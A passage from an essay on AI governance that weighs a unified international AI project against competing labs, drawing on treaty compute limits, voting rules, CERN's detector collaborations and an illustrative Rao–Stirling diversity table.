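The draft treaty limits a single training run to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), DeepSeek V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the limit is roughly 300 times higher. Most of the outside programmes could continue for years without reaching it. An outsider who needed to test a method at frontier scale would have to ask the project for permission and accept oversight to ensure that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

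Under Forethought's voting rules, choosing which lab gets the contract requires a two-thirds majority. The division of money among research methods isn't on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would settle it. With 52% of the votes, the United States could end funding for an unpopular method by itself.

LAION's facility would add to the existing labs instead of replacing them, so it would threaten their variety much less. CERN itself protects variety more strongly than any of the three plans would. Two large collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, built detectors of different designs, and both found evidence of the Higgs boson in 2012. Universities and national agencies paid for much of the equipment, so CERN's managers couldn't simply give it to someone else. But the detectors share one accelerator, and CERN closed the previous accelerator in 2000 to make room for it, over the objections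 of physicists who thought they were about to find the Higgs there. An AI project organized like CERN could have several independent post-training teams that all depend on one pretrained model.

### Comparing the labs with a particular design

The relevant comparison is between the variety among the labs now and the variety that a given design would protect. The Rao–Stirling index can illustrate this with the earlier example, in which four companies with slightly different versions of method A had 90% of the effort, and methods B and C had 5% each.

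| Arrangement | D |
|---|---|
| Four companies, with versions of A 0.1 apart | 0.19 |
| Four companies, with versions of A 0.3 apart | 0.31 |
| Unified project with one version of A, and 10% each reserved for B and C | 0.24 |
| The same project after its managers cut B and C to 1% each | 0.03 |

If the companies' versions of A are only 0.1 apart, the unified project has more variety than the companies for as long as it keeps its reserved budgets. Those budgets could be cut, however, and the project matches the companies on average only if the budgets have about a 77% chance of surviving. If the versions are 0.3 apart, the project has less variety even with its budgets intact. These numbers are invented, but a defender of unification still has to argue both that the labs differ little now and that the budgets would remain reserved.

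### Permission to differ

The standard objection to a written guarantee of internal variety is that whoever wrote it can withdraw it. Forethought argued in a 2024 note that safeguards on power would be easier to abandon in a single project, because there they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Google merged its two labs after they had coexisted for nine years, and FAIR's separate existence didn't protect its staff. A rival company with its own money can take a different approach without needing another company's permission.

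This argument is strong, but labs that are free to pursue different methods won't necessarily do so. The frontier labs have had that freedom all along and, as far as outsiders can tell, nearly all of them chose transformers. Google also ended its internal rivalry because of pressure from OpenAI. A project with no serious competitor, at home or abroad, might have less reason to concentrate on one method.

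A guarantee would be harder to withdraw if the money and chips belonged to separate organisations from the start, as much of the equipment at CERN does. Even then, the project's founders would have to choose which methods to protect. Comanor and Scherer write that the American military once issued a dozen research contracts to find a way of packing more transistors into a small space. None succeeded. Fairchild and Texas Instruments developed the integrated circuit instead, and Fairchild's staff used company money for their part of the work, after the company's predecessor had repeatedly failed to win one of the contracts.
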